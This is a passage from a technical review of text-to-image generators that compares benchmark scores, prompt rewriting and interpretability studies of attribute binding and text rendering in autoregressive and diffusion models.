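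Grading starts with easy questions, such as whether the picture shows many dice. A picture that fails one of these gets zero. For most of the hard questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash first marks the evidence on the picture, for example by drawing a box around every die. An ordinary program then counts the boxes and adds up the numbers. The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which the picture passes every hard question, while the relaxed score gives partial credit. Human answers agreed with the automatic verdicts on 95.3% of 365 questions. On 117 questions that need marked evidence, agreement was 91.5% with the marks and 68.4% without them.

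| Generator | Strict score | Relaxed score | Strict score for text fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 | 41.5 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 | 30.4 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4 | 25.4 | 19.5 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 20.8 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 6.0 | 15.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2 | 14.9 | 11.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |

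GPT-Image-1.5 scores 97 on text in UniGenBench++ and 10 here. Both scores can be right, because Hu and colleagues deliberately chose hard prompts. They had an AI model draft about 1,600 task descriptions, tested them on five generators, and kept the tasks with low average scores. A strict score of 14.9 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-Image-2.5 gets 85% of ordinary requests wrong.

The selection of tasks may also distort the ranking. GPT-Image-2, GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana 2 were among the five generators used to filter the tasks, so the benchmark contains tasks that they in particular had failed. Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-2.5 weren't used, which may exaggerate their lead. On the other hand, Hu and colleagues leave out pictures in which Gemini can't locate the evidence. This happens more often with weaker generators, so their scores are probably too high.

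The scores also vary by chance from run to run. When Hu and colleagues ran GPT-Image-2.5 a second time, its overall strict score fell only slightly, from 14.9 to 14.2, but its text-fidelity score fell from 30.4 to 25.6.

Text fidelity also covers much more than spelling, so a generator can spell every word correctly and still fail. One prompt asks for a page with 12 rhyming lines that all end in "-ation", and others set requirements for font size or Spanish punctuation. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, write a web page instead of generating an image, and a browser then drew the page. It scored 65.4 on text fidelity, far above any image generator, but still failed more than a third of the text tasks. Browsers draw letters from fonts, so the letters themselves should be well formed, and most of the failures presumably come from the choice or arrangement of the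 words.

### The same generator with rewritten prompts

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues rewrote the prompts before giving them to GPT-Image-2.5. The rewriters were GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI language model, and PromptEnhancer-32B, a model made for improving image prompts. The image model and the marking stayed the same. The table shows strict scores.

| Area | Original prompts | PromptEnhancer-32B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
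|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 14.9 | 15.1 | 33.0 |
| Text fidelity | 30.4 | 26.9 | 62.2 |
| Latent computation | 6.5 | 15.2 | 55.8 |
| Quantity and precision | 13.2 | 16.7 | 24.3 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4 | 8.9 | 12.5 |

"Latent computation" means that the prompt doesn't state the answer, as in the dice task. GPT-5.6 Sol can choose 23 numbers that add up to 131, or write the 12 rhyming lines, and the image model then only has to draw them. This would explain why the largest gains are in latent computation and text. Rewriting didn't help with spatial tasks, where a description in words may not make the drawing any easier. The gain depends on how much of the problem the rewriter solves. A longer or more polished prompt isn't enough, since PromptEnhancer-32B changed the overall score by less than the difference between the two runs with the original prompts.

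Adding GPT-5.6 Sol as a rewriter raised the overall score on this benchmark by 18 points, more than the roughly 10 points OpenAI gained between GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-2.5.

Rewriting also helps with simple binding prompts. For "a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave", one rewritten version describes the bus on the left in its own sentences, then the microwave on the right, and adds that the two don't overlap. With prompts like this, the human scores on GenEval rose sharply for two open generators that use CLIP:

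| Generator | Human score, original prompts | Human score, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0 | 92.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 96.7 |

The gap between Flux.1-dev and Gemini on GenEval shrank from 20 points to 1.4 without any change to either generator's weights. These scores show that a generator can get a nearly perfect result on this benchmark without any repair to its internals. It's unclear exactly how much binding improved, because the scores cover all of GenEval, including counting and positions.

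### How much of the improvement is real?

A benchmark score measures a whole system, including any rewriting or planning before the drawing, on prompts that someone chose and by a particular judge's standards. It can't show which part of the system improved. But the pictures have improved a great deal, and neither drift nor lenient marking can account for that.

For OpenAI's generators, the best check comes from Wang and colleagues, who had five people judge 1,200 test points on pictures from ten generators. Gemini's judgments differed from the human majority on 14% of them, but GPT-Image-1.5 led DALL-E 3 by 21.7 points either way, with scores of 94.2 and 72.5 from people and 92.5 and 70.8 from Gemini. The sample mixes all kinds of test points, so it doesn't confirm the gains in spelling or attributes separately. But Gemini's judgments matched people's on 87.5% of the test points about text,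 and errors on that scale could hardly produce the jump from 24 to 97.

The strongest evidence on attributes comes from the human judgments for GenEval 2, although Kamath and colleagues didn't test any OpenAI generator. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew 30.4% of the requested attributes correctly, SDXL 42.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 91.4%. The prompts often combine objects and attributes in unusual ways, such as a green bagel beside a metal flamingo, so a generator can't do well just by giving objects their familiar colors.

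The rankings of the leading generators are much less reliable, because they depend on which prompts are chosen and whether a rewriter is used. Binding errors also persist. In the four strongest generators that Kamath and colleagues tested, many of the remaining attribute errors occurred when a prompt gave different attributes to different objects.

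## Do open autoregressive generators make the same errors?

Open autoregressive generators also put colors on the wrong objects and misspell words, sometimes more often than diffusion generators do. Generating a picture piece by piece is therefore not enough to prevent these errors, though it may help in OpenAI's models. Because the weights are public, researchers have examined the internals of these generators and found some causes that differ from those in Stable Diffusion.

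### Two objects in two colors

*DraCo* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists GenEval scores for the autoregressive generators LlamaGen and Janus-Pro, which predict image tokens row by row, and for the diffusion generators SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

| Generator | One object | Two objects | One object in a given color | Two objects in two colors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
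| SDXL | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The last column is GenEval's color attribution test. LlamaGen passes 4% of these prompts and SDXL 23%. Some of LlamaGen's failures probably come from missing objects, because it draws both objects in only 34% of the prompts that ask for two objects without colors. If it draws both about as often when the prompt adds colors, then roughly 12% of its pictures with both objects also have the right colors. The same calculation gives 31% for SDXL. By this estimate, SDXL's rate is about 2.6 times LlamaGen's, whereas its raw score is almost 6 times LlamaGen's.

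The comparison isn't a fair test of autoregression. *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion* (2024) introduced LlamaGen, whose text-to-image version has 775 million parameters, less than a third as many as SDXL's denoising network. Its developers trained it first on LAION-COCO, a collection of captioned web images, and then on images of high aesthetic quality. Size probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive* (2024) found that LlamaGen also trailed diffusion models of similar size on prompts that combine several objects and attributes. The models in that study still differed in their training data and in how they compress images, and the paper suggests that a better-suited visual tokenizer might help.

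LlamaGen's low score is more surprising because it uses a T5-family text encoder, which relies on the wrong adjective less often than CLIP does, while SDXL has only CLIP encoders. A better encoder evidently doesn't guarantee better binding if the rest of the generator is weak.

Autoregressive generators can also do well on this test. Janus-Pro scores 0.66, slightly above Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The scores of the two autoregressive models differ much more than those of the better autoregressive model and the better diffusion model, so knowing that a generator is autoregressive reveals little about how well it binds colors.

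The errors return on harder prompts. *LOCUS* (Huang, 2026) tested Janus-Pro on GenEval++, a benchmark of 280 prompts with stricter marking, and the model passed 24.6%. It passed 37.5% of the prompts that test only color or only counting, and 19.5% of those that test several requirements together. Janus-Pro passed 45% of the color prompts and 30% of the counting prompts, so if the two kinds of failure were independent, it would pass 13.5% of prompts that test both. It passed 12.5%, so the lower score on combined prompts doesn't by itself show that the model has a special problem with combinations.

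Diffusion generators cover the whole range on this benchmark. SDXL scores about 6% and FLUX.1-dev about 31%, while Qwen-Image, another diffusion generator, reaches 67.5%.

### Reading a color and changing it

Janus-Pro has no separate text encoder like CLIP. The same transformer processes the prompt's tokens and the image tokens, generating 576 image tokens in a 24-by-24 grid. CLIP's vectors therefore can't explain Janus-Pro's errors.

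Huang first checked whether the vectors at the image tokens contain information about color. A probe trained on these vectors identified which of ten colors the finished object had 67.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks the vectors down into separate features, found 148 features that each respond to a particular color.

Huang then used this information to try to change the picture, adding the vector-space direction for a color to the vectors of the earliest image tokens. The edit strengthened the color if the prompt already asked for it. But when the prompt asked for a different color, such as a blue car that the edit pushed toward red, the edit overrode the requested color in only 26.7% of trials, about as often as a random direction did. When Huang added the same color direction at all 576 steps, it overrode the requested color almost every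 time.

So the direction was effective, but the early tokens were the wrong place to apply it. A probe can't show this, because it tests only whether the information is present. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a related mismatch between what a vector seems to represent and what it does in a vision transformer that counts objects. Copying the middle-layer vector for one object from a picture of two objects into a picture of one changed the network's count from one to two.

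### Turning a blue car red

To find out where a color can still change, Huang used activation patching. The experiment has three steps:

1. Run Janus-Pro on "a red car" and save the vectors that each layer computes at every image token.
2. Run it on "a blue car", but replace the vectors in one layer, over a chosen window of steps, with the saved ones.
3. Check whether the car in the new picture is red.

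Huang repeated this with other pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute. For an attribute $a$ and a window of steps $W$, the result is the flip rate

$$C_a(W) = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which the attribute changes}}{\text{number of pairs tested}} .$$

In all six layers tested, replacing the first 11 or 64 steps almost never changed the color, while replacing all 576 steps changed it. Whether a patch changes the color therefore depends much more on which steps it covers than on which layer it targets.

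Two controls make it unlikely that just any large disturbance would change the color. Replacing the vectors at every step with ones saved from a pair of prompts about size instead of color changed the color in none of six pairs. Vectors from the right color prompt also changed none of the six when Huang replaced only the first 11 steps. The results were slightly less consistent in a larger set of 24 color pairs, where 23 changed with the right vectors at every step, 5 with vectors from a prompt about another attribute, and 2 with the right vectors at only the early steps.

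Huang then replaced longer and longer stretches from the start of the sequence and noted when the flip rate first reached 50%:

| Attribute | Step at which half the pairs change | 95% confidence interval | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 48 | 24–352 | 8 |
| Position | 84 | 72–168 | 3 |
| Size | 163 | 128–327 | 12 |
| Color | 186 | 156–220 | 11 |
| Material | 232 | 184–402 | 9 |

Each row of the picture has 24 tokens, so step 48 comes after two rows and step 84 comes halfway through the fourth. At that point the picture may show little more than sky or wall, but the number and arrangement of the objects are already largely settled. Color is largely settled after about eight rows, when the upper part of the car is usually visible.

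The samples are small, and the estimate for position comes from only three pairs. The interval for count extends beyond the estimates for all three appearance attributes. Object presence took until step 216, although it might seem to belong with count and position. When a second model judged the pictures, on a slightly different set of pairs, count reached 50% at step 120 and size at step 128, only eight steps apart. The evidence that position comes before color and material is better, especially since other models show the same order.

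Another experiment compared two windows of equal length, the first 144 steps and the next 144. Moving the patch from the first window to the second raised the flip rate for color and size from 29% to 58% and lowered it for count and position from 62% to 52%. The combined effect was 39 points, but the confidence interval runs from 1 to 78, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

When Huang replaced only the earliest vectors with those from a prompt for another color, that color tinted the background while the object kept the color in its own prompt. To someone who saw only the picture, this would look like leakage. A different kind of intervention can produce a similar picture in a diffusion generator. *DifFRACT* (2026) traced color leakage for "a red apple and a blue cup" to features that carry the wrong color from the text. Amplifying those features turned the cup red with three of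 five random seeds and colored the background instead with the other two.

### Is the color tied to the object or to the step?

Janus-Pro draws from top to bottom, so later steps fill lower parts of the picture. Huang tried to separate timing from position by placing objects at the top, center or bottom and replacing four rows at a time.

| Rows replaced | Pairs in which the color changed |
|---|---|
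| 1–4 | 5% |
| 5–8 | 37% |
| 9–12 | 32% |
| 13–16 | 16% |
| 17–20 | 0% |
| 21–24 | 0% |

The results only partly support Huang's conclusion that the important region follows the object rather than the drawing order. The rows whose omission did the most damage were lower when the object was in the center than when it was at the top. But replacing the bottom eight rows never changed a color, even though 6 of the 19 combinations of object and placement put the object at the bottom. The color of those objects may depend on vectors in the rows above them, or the prompts may not have moved the objects far enough.

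No single band controls the color. Replacing the most effective band alone changed it in 37% of pairs, while leaving any one band out of a full replacement lowered the flip rate by at most 13 points. The bands evidently work together and can partly substitute for each other, which makes their separate contributions hard to interpret. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that, in language models, patching one site at a time can miss interactions between sites, and that patching two together usually makes those interactions much more visible. Huang's wider windows avoid some of this problem, but the results in the table above do not.

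Huang also tested the timing by trying to repair faulty pictures. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, first identifies the attribute that went wrong. The repair method then adjusts the vectors at 16 token positions by trial and error and generates the picture again. When Huang used the flip rates to choose positions for the failed attribute, Janus-Pro's score on GenEval++ rose from 24.6% to 46.8%. Adjusting 16 positions late in the sequence instead gave a score of 23.2%.

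So late changes do almost nothing, as the patching experiments predict. The evidence that each attribute has a special window is weaker. Adjusting the first tokens regardless of the error already raised the score to 43.6%. On the 40 color prompts, adjusting a solid block in the middle of the sequence, where color repair should work best, raised the score only from 45% to 47.5%, a gain of one prompt. Randomly placed windows did best on these prompts, with 62.5%, and Huang's choice of positions reached 57.5%. Huang suggests that positions spread out over the object work better than a solid block because they include more of the steps at which the network uses the color word.

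### The same order in two other models

Huang repeated part of the study on LlamaGen-XL and Lumina-mGPT 2.0, two open autoregressive generators that differ from Janus-Pro in how they handle text and compress pictures. Sequence lengths vary widely, so the useful comparison is the share of the sequence Huang had to replace before half the pairs changed.

| Model | Image tokens | Position | Color | Material |
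|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 576 | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| LlamaGen-XL | 256 | 6% | 25% | 50% |
| Lumina-mGPT 2.0 | 9,216 | 33% | 50% | not tested |

Position comes before color in all three models. On LlamaGen-XL, this result rests on 34 pairs for position and 40 for color, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. The early timing of count wasn't replicated. On LlamaGen-XL, count reached 50% after 80 tokens, compared with 64 for color, and the two intervals overlap. Huang replaced only stretches from the start of the sequence in these two models, so the results confirm that position comes before color, but not that the middle of the sequence matters most for color or that the important region follows the object.

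The LlamaGen-XL experiment is easier to visualize than the original. Huang replaced the vectors just before the network's output with those from generating a red car, and doing so at every step reproduced the red car's picture exactly. Replacing only the first 64 must therefore have put the first 64 tokens of that picture on the canvas, after which LlamaGen continued with the prompt "a blue car". In effect, the experiment tests how much of a red car has to be there before the rest comes out red too, and it found that about a quarter of the picture is enough.

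Huang proposes that the layout has to be fixed early because later tokens can use earlier ones but can't revise them. Color comes later, in this explanation, because the network rereads the color word in the prompt each time it draws part of the object. Huang didn't measure attention, so the rereading is a hypothesis without direct evidence.

The patching results are also consistent with another explanation, that the network partly copies colors from the tokens it has already drawn. After a quarter to a third of the sequence, a patched picture often came out red even though the prompt for the remaining steps contained "blue". If each part of the car took its color only from the prompt, the lower part should have been blue. The prompt may supply the color at first, and the tokens already drawn may then maintain it.

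Rereading the prompt and copying from earlier tokens would cause binding errors in different ways. Given "a red apple and a green bag", a generator that rereads the prompt might use the word "red" while drawing the bag. One that copies from earlier tokens might read the prompt correctly but still copy red from the apple next to the bag. Huang's color experiments show when a color becomes hard to change, but they can't show which of these errors happens, because each prompt had only one object and one color.

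### Models that work from coarse to fine

Next-scale generators, the autoregressive models that start with a tiny version of the picture, also vary widely in how well they bind colors. In *Training-Free Semantic Correction for Autoregressive Visual Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report T2I-CompBench color scores of 0.53 for STAR and 0.81 for InfinityStar, both next-scale models.

Chen and colleagues argue that an error at a coarse scale carries forward, because each finer version builds on the earlier ones and the model can't go back. They support this with a theorem that something missing from the coarse version can't appear later. But the theorem assumes that finer scales only refine what is already present, which is almost the same as the conclusion. Their experiment is better evidence. At every fourth scale, they had the model finish a preview, asked a vision-language model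 what was wrong with it, then went back one scale and tried again with corrective prompts. This raised InfinityStar's shape score from 0.55 to 0.63, but its color score only from 0.81 to 0.83. STAR's color score rose from 0.53 to 0.55. Going back evidently helps, but most of the color errors remained.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, looked for the places where a concept such as "The Batman" enters the picture. For every layer $\ell$, scale $s$ and position $p$, they measured how much the concept's words contribute through attention:

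$$\text{score}_{\ell,s,p} = \left\lVert \left[\, \sum_{j \in c} \text{attn}^{1}_{p,j}\, v^{1}_{j}\,;\ \dots\ ;\ \sum_{j \in c} \text{attn}^{H}_{p,j}\, v^{H}_{j} \right] \right\rVert_2 .$$

The sums run over the words $j$ that name the concept $c$. Each of the $H$ attention heads multiplies the word's value vector by the attention weight, and the brackets concatenate the results from all the heads. The score is the length of the resulting vector. It resembles the measure Zarei and colleagues used inside CLIP.

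Jiang and colleagues then intervened at the positions with the highest scores. For a prompt like "The Batman walking in a snowy forest", they gave those positions the text vectors for "a person walking in a snowy forest" and kept the original prompt everywhere else. Batman largely disappeared and the forest stayed. So the high-scoring positions do affect the picture, which an attention map alone couldn't show.

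In the experiments with Infinity, 94.7% of the targeted signal was in the first two scales, where the whole picture is only a handful of tokens. This figure isn't broken down by concept, and it covers people, styles and forbidden content, not the pairing of colors with objects. Still, it suggests that the timing differs from Janus-Pro's, with Infinity receiving much of its information about what to draw before it has room for detail. At the first scale, a single token represents the entire picture, so an apple and a bag can't yet have separate places for their colors. If a next-scale model mixes up the two colors, the mistake could arise at that scale or at a later one, when the objects first occupy different tokens.

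Li and colleagues found another difference, this time between Infinity-2B and two diffusion generators, FLUX.1 and Z-Image. They studied attention sinks, which are positions that receive far more attention than their content seems to justify. Softmax weights always add up to one, so when no position is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere and tends to collect at the same few positions.

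In Infinity-2B, the first token was the strongest attention sink in 37.5% of the heads examined and among the five strongest in all of them. In the diffusion generators, the first position was the strongest sink in fewer than 1% of heads. The sinks in those models were at certain text positions, at the border between text and image tokens, and in the corners of the image.

Removing the sinks hurt Infinity-2B much more than FLUX.1. Without its first token, Infinity-2B's GenEval score fell from 64.6 to 11.4. When Li and colleagues kept the token for the first three scales and then removed it, the score was 62.9, so the token matters mostly in those scales. Removing three of FLUX.1's sinks throughout generation lowered its score only from 67.1 to 64.8.

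In Infinity-2B, the first token is also the coarsest version of the picture. Removing it takes away real content, so the resulting drop doesn't show that sinks themselves are important. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as a measure of how sensitive each model is to losing these positions. The study includes only one autoregressive model, so the difference could come from the coarse-to-fine order or some other feature of Infinity-2B rather than autoregression. But Infinity-2B and FLUX.1 had nearly the same GenEval score before any intervention, so two generators can follow prompts about equally well while depending on very different internal structures.

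### Letters lost before any prediction

In autoregressive generators, spelling can fail in the visual tokenizer, which doesn't receive the prompt. Janus-Pro's tokenizer represents each patch of 16 by 16 pixels with one of 16,384 codes. A single code may have to represent a whole small letter, and the same set of codes also has to cover fur, grass, faces and everything else, so a thin stroke can disappear.

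Researchers can measure this loss without generating anything. They convert an existing picture that contains writing into codes and back into pixels, then check whether the words are still legible. Because the test involves no prompt or prediction, any loss of letters is due to the tokenizer.

In *VTBench*, Lin, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 100 movie posters and 100 images of research abstracts. They used the vision-language model Gemma 3 to read each picture before and after, and calculated the character error rate. The table includes the autoencoders of two diffusion generators, which store continuous numbers instead of codes.

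| Component | Picture width in pixels | Error rate, posters | Error rate, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro tokenizer | 384 | 66% | 106% |
| Chameleon tokenizer | 512 | 58% | 72% |
| LlamaGen tokenizer | 512 | 48% | 90% |
| VAR tokenizer | 512 | 19% | 13% |
| BSQ-ViT tokenizer | 256 | 11% | 5% |
| Infinity tokenizer (larger version) | 1024 | 4% | 0.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev autoencoder | 1024 | 5% | 0.2% |
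| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large autoencoder | 1024 | 0.02% | 0.01% |

An error rate can exceed 100% because extra characters count as errors. Janus-Pro's tokenizer loses most of the text on a poster before the generator predicts any tokens. Improving how the generator processes the prompt or chooses tokens could not fully make up for that loss.

Some of the comparisons are unfair because the pictures differ in size, and text is harder to preserve at 384 pixels than at 1024. But size can't be the main explanation, because BSQ-ViT, which also uses discrete codes but forms them differently, kept nearly all of the text in the abstracts at only 256 pixels. At 1024 pixels, Infinity's tokenizer did about as well as the autoencoder of FLUX.1-dev. Lin and colleagues conclude that continuous autoencoders have a clear overall advantage, which is true for most of the tokenizers they tested, but the exceptions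 show that an autoregressive generator doesn't have to lose letters this way.

The reading software adds some noise to the measured error rates. FLUX.1-dev's autoencoder reproduced the posters more accurately, pixel by pixel, than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's, yet had a much higher measured error rate. Differences of a few points are therefore hard to interpret, unlike the difference between 66% and 4%.

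*Residual Decoder Adapter* shows how much of this damage carries over into generated pictures. The method leaves the generator and its codes alone and adds a second decoder, which looks up the same code numbers in an additional codebook of fine details. From these it predicts a correction $\Delta\hat I$ to the original decoder's picture $\hat I$:

$$\hat I_{\text{final}} = \hat I + \Delta \hat I .$$

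The developers trained the addition on five million pictures with text. They first applied it to a small version of Janus-Pro that had received extra training on text-heavy pictures. The share of words drawn correctly rose from 24.5% to 58.3% on one benchmark and from 12.8% to 36.8% on another.

This repair is easier to interpret than most of those for Stable Diffusion, because the generator predicts tokens as before and only the decoder that turns them into pixels changes. The tokens must therefore have contained enough information for many words that the original decoder had made illegible. The new decoder may have learned to turn vague shapes into plausible letters, but it never sees the prompt, so it can't get the intended wording from it.

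Ordinary Janus-Pro benefited much less. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 8.9% to 10.1% on a different benchmark. *Residual Decoder Adapter* attributes this to the fact that, without the extra training, the generator is also bad at predicting the tokens for text, and a better decoder can't correct wrong tokens. Even the specially trained version improved only from 1.4% to 1.8% on a third set of prompts, which asked for text within more complex scenes.

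Janus-Pro and FLUX.1-dev have similar overall GenEval scores (0.80 and 0.82 in the same paper), but Janus-Pro is far worse at writing text in images. This fits the evidence from the T5 and ByT5 generators that how well a model handles objects and colors is a poor predictor of how well it spells.

### One misspelled sign, two possible faults

Suppose SDXL and Janus-Pro both draw a shop sign on which "BAKERY" is illegible. In SDXL, the most likely cause is that the image network received too little information about the letters, since adding an encoder that reads individual characters greatly improved its spelling. In the version of Janus-Pro trained on text, the network may have chosen suitable tokens that its decoder then failed to turn into clear letters. Adding a character-reading encoder wouldn't make that decoder's letters clearer, and the adapter wouldn't help SDXL because SDXL has no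 codebook to attach it to.

Researchers have established less about color errors in the autoregressive models, but the same caution applies. In Stable Diffusion, a contaminated CLIP vector could put a red patch on a green bag. Janus-Pro has no CLIP encoder, so the same patch would need another cause, perhaps attention to the wrong word or a continuation of the apple's red tokens. Someone who saw only the two pictures could count the same error twice and miss that the generators had failed in different places.

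## Can diffusion generators lose these errors without becoming autoregressive?

Diffusion generators have already lost most of these errors. Esser and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 1.5 passed 6% of GenEval's prompts with two objects in two colors, SDXL passed 23%, and the largest version of Stable Diffusion 3, with 8 billion parameters, passed 60%. (*DraCo* calls that version Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but a model of Medium's size, 2 billion parameters, passed 36%.) In the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen-Image passed 77%, and 83% after further training, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1 passed 61%. A generator can therefore match GPT Image 1's binding without making a picture piece by piece.

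It is harder to tell which changes produced the improvement, because developers usually changed the text encoder, the captions, the image network and the later training together. A few ablations (experiments that change or remove one component and keep the rest) separate some of the effects.

### Diffusion and closed generators on the same tests

Qwen-Image's text encoder is Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. A diffusion transformer with 20 billion parameters draws the picture using joint attention. LongCat-Image, from the Chinese company Meituan, uses the same encoder and a smaller diffusion network of 6 billion parameters. Its scores come from the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), and the other scores come from the Qwen report.

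| Generator | Weights | Two objects in two colors | Two to five English texts per picture | Long English text | Long Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | Open | 45% | 50% | 61% | 0.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Open | 47% | 65% | not reported | not reported |
| LongCat-Image | Open | 73% | 87% | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen-Image | Open | 77% | 83% | 94% | 95% |
| Seedream 3.0 | Closed | 80% | 59% | 90% | 88% |
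| GPT Image 1 | Closed | 61% | 86% | 96% | 62% |

Every generator in the table except GPT Image 1 uses diffusion, including ByteDance's Seedream 3.0, which the Qwen team lists as using the same kind of diffusion transformer. So a closed generator can be good at binding without being autoregressive.

GPT Image 1 probably binds colors better than its GenEval score of 61% suggests, because the benchmark's object detector rejects many correct pictures from strong generators. But the same detector scored Qwen-Image's pictures, so its errors explain the gap only if they affected GPT Image 1 more. GPT Image 1 scores higher on TIIF, a benchmark of more intricate instructions. The two generators are about even on short prompts that test attributes alone (91 and 90.5). When prompts combine attributes with relations between objects, GPT Image 1 scores 87 and Qwen-Image 79. On basic reasoning, the scores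 are 96 and 80.

The successor, Qwen-Image-2.0, still uses diffusion with joint attention but has a newer vision-language encoder, Qwen3-VL. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives no scores for binding or spelling. It reports that the model ranked ninth worldwide in April 2026 on LMArena, where users choose between two pictures without knowing which models made them. It also shows examples of long Chinese texts in which GPT-Image-2 made many more mistakes than Qwen-Image-2.0. The Qwen team chose those examples, so they show that a diffusion generator can sometimes beat a leading closed model at spelling, but not how often.

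### What a better text encoder adds

Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders, two from the CLIP family and a large T5. Esser and colleagues switched off T5 and had people compare the images with those from the full model. The version without T5 won 50% of the comparisons for visual quality, as expected if T5 made no difference, but 46% for following the prompt and 38% for the text written in the images.

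So T5 matters most for spelling, which fits the evidence that its vectors retain much of a word's spelling even though it processes subword tokens. Its effect on prompt following is surprisingly small, given how much of the binding problem in early Stable Diffusion came from CLIP. The 46% covers prompts of all kinds, though, so the effect could be larger on prompts with several colored objects. Esser and colleagues also switched off encoders at random during training, which trained the image network to work without T5. The test therefore measures how much this network depends on T5, and a network trained with CLIP alone might have performed differently.

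An earlier comparison, in the Imagen paper *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), did train separate models with T5 and CLIP as text encoders. People preferred the T5 model's pictures on DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, but the two models had similar automatic scores on ordinary captions from COCO. Enlarging the text encoder also improved the pictures more than enlarging the diffusion network did. But the image network also matters, since DeepFloyd's larger version bound colors much better than its smaller one with the same kind of encoder.

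The evidence for vision-language encoders is weaker. The Qwen team chose Qwen2.5-VL partly because its training had already aligned words with pictures, but their report on Qwen-Image includes no results for the model with a different encoder. They also put a fixed instruction before every prompt to describe the objects' color, quantity, text, shape, size, texture and spatial relationships. This may make the encoder's vectors represent those properties more clearly, but the report includes no separate test of the instruction either.

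### What joint attention adds

Esser and colleagues trained several image networks on the same data to compare ways of feeding in the prompt. One used cross-attention. Another put text and image vectors in one sequence and processed both with the same weights. Their own design also joined text and image vectors for attention but gave each type its own weights.

The design with separate weights did best, cross-attention came next, and the single sequence with shared weights did worst. Both the best and the worst network used joint attention, so joint attention alone didn't produce the gain. Separate weights may help because text vectors and image vectors are very different kinds of data. They also add parameters, which could account for part of the difference.

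Esser and colleagues compared the networks by their loss, a realism score and a CLIP score for how well pictures matched captions. None of these directly measures binding, and CLIP is bad at detecting swapped attributes. Joint attention could well help a generator keep "red" with "apple", but this experiment doesn't show that it does.

### Better captions

The effect of captions on binding is much clearer. Betker and colleagues, who developed DALL-E 3, showed in 2023 that detailed synthetic captions can greatly improve a generator. Esser and colleagues, who adopted the idea, write that human captions tend to name the main subject and leave out the background, the composition and any text in the picture.

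Suppose a training picture shows a red apple beside a green bag, and its caption is "healthy lunch". The network must learn to draw the green bag without the words "green" or "bag" in its input. Thousands of such examples teach it to fill in colors based on what is common in its training pictures. A caption that names both objects and their colors lets it learn to use those words instead.

Esser and colleagues tested this by training two models of the same design for 250,000 steps each. One used only the original captions. The other used the same captions after CogVLM, a vision-language model, had rewritten half of them.

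| GenEval category | Original captions | Half synthetic captions |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| Two objects | 41.4% | 52.5% |
| One object in a given color | 71.5% | 68.1% |
| Two objects in two colors | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| Position | 6.5% | 18.0% |
| Counting | 33.4% | 41.6% |

The share of pictures with two correctly colored objects more than doubled, partly because the model drew both objects more often. The calculation used for LlamaGen and SDXL suggests that, among pictures with both objects, the share with the right colors rose from about 28% before the change to 47% after it. The score for a single colored object fell slightly, so the model didn't get better at producing colors in general. Most of the remaining gain must have come from assigning colors to the right objects.

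This is the best evidence that binding can improve without changing the encoder, the network or the diffusion process. It comes from one pair of training runs and doesn't cover spelling. Better captions also don't solve the whole problem, since DALL-E 3 passed only 45% of the two-color prompts. DALL-E 2 passed 19%, but the captions weren't the only difference between the two models.

A generator trained on detailed captions works best with detailed prompts, but users often type only a few words. The LongCat team therefore considers prompt rewriting essential and uses LongCat-Image's own text encoder for it. This mismatch may also explain why rewriting raised Flux.1-dev's human scores on GenEval so much. Besides separating the objects more clearly, the longer prompts probably look more like its training captions.

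### Size, resolution and later training

Esser and colleagues also trained versions of Stable Diffusion 3 in four sizes. At 512 by 512 pixels, their scores for two objects in two colors were 34%, 36%, 37% and 43%, from smallest to largest. Even the smallest beat SDXL, which scored 23% with a larger denoising network, so size alone can't explain the progress from SDXL to Stable Diffusion 3.

Two further changes raised the largest version's score from 43% to 60%. Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of pictures where people have marked the better one, added 4 points. Moving to 1024 by 1024 pixels added the other 13. Higher resolution gives each object more image regions, which may reduce leakage, but it may also simply make the objects easier for GenEval's detector to recognize.

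Qwen-Image also improved after its main training, from 77% to 83% on these prompts. The Qwen team first trained it on human choices between pictures, then had it generate groups of pictures for the same prompt and rewarded the better ones. Feedback on finished pictures can therefore make a diffusion generator more reliable at binding without changing its architecture.

### Teaching a diffusion generator to write

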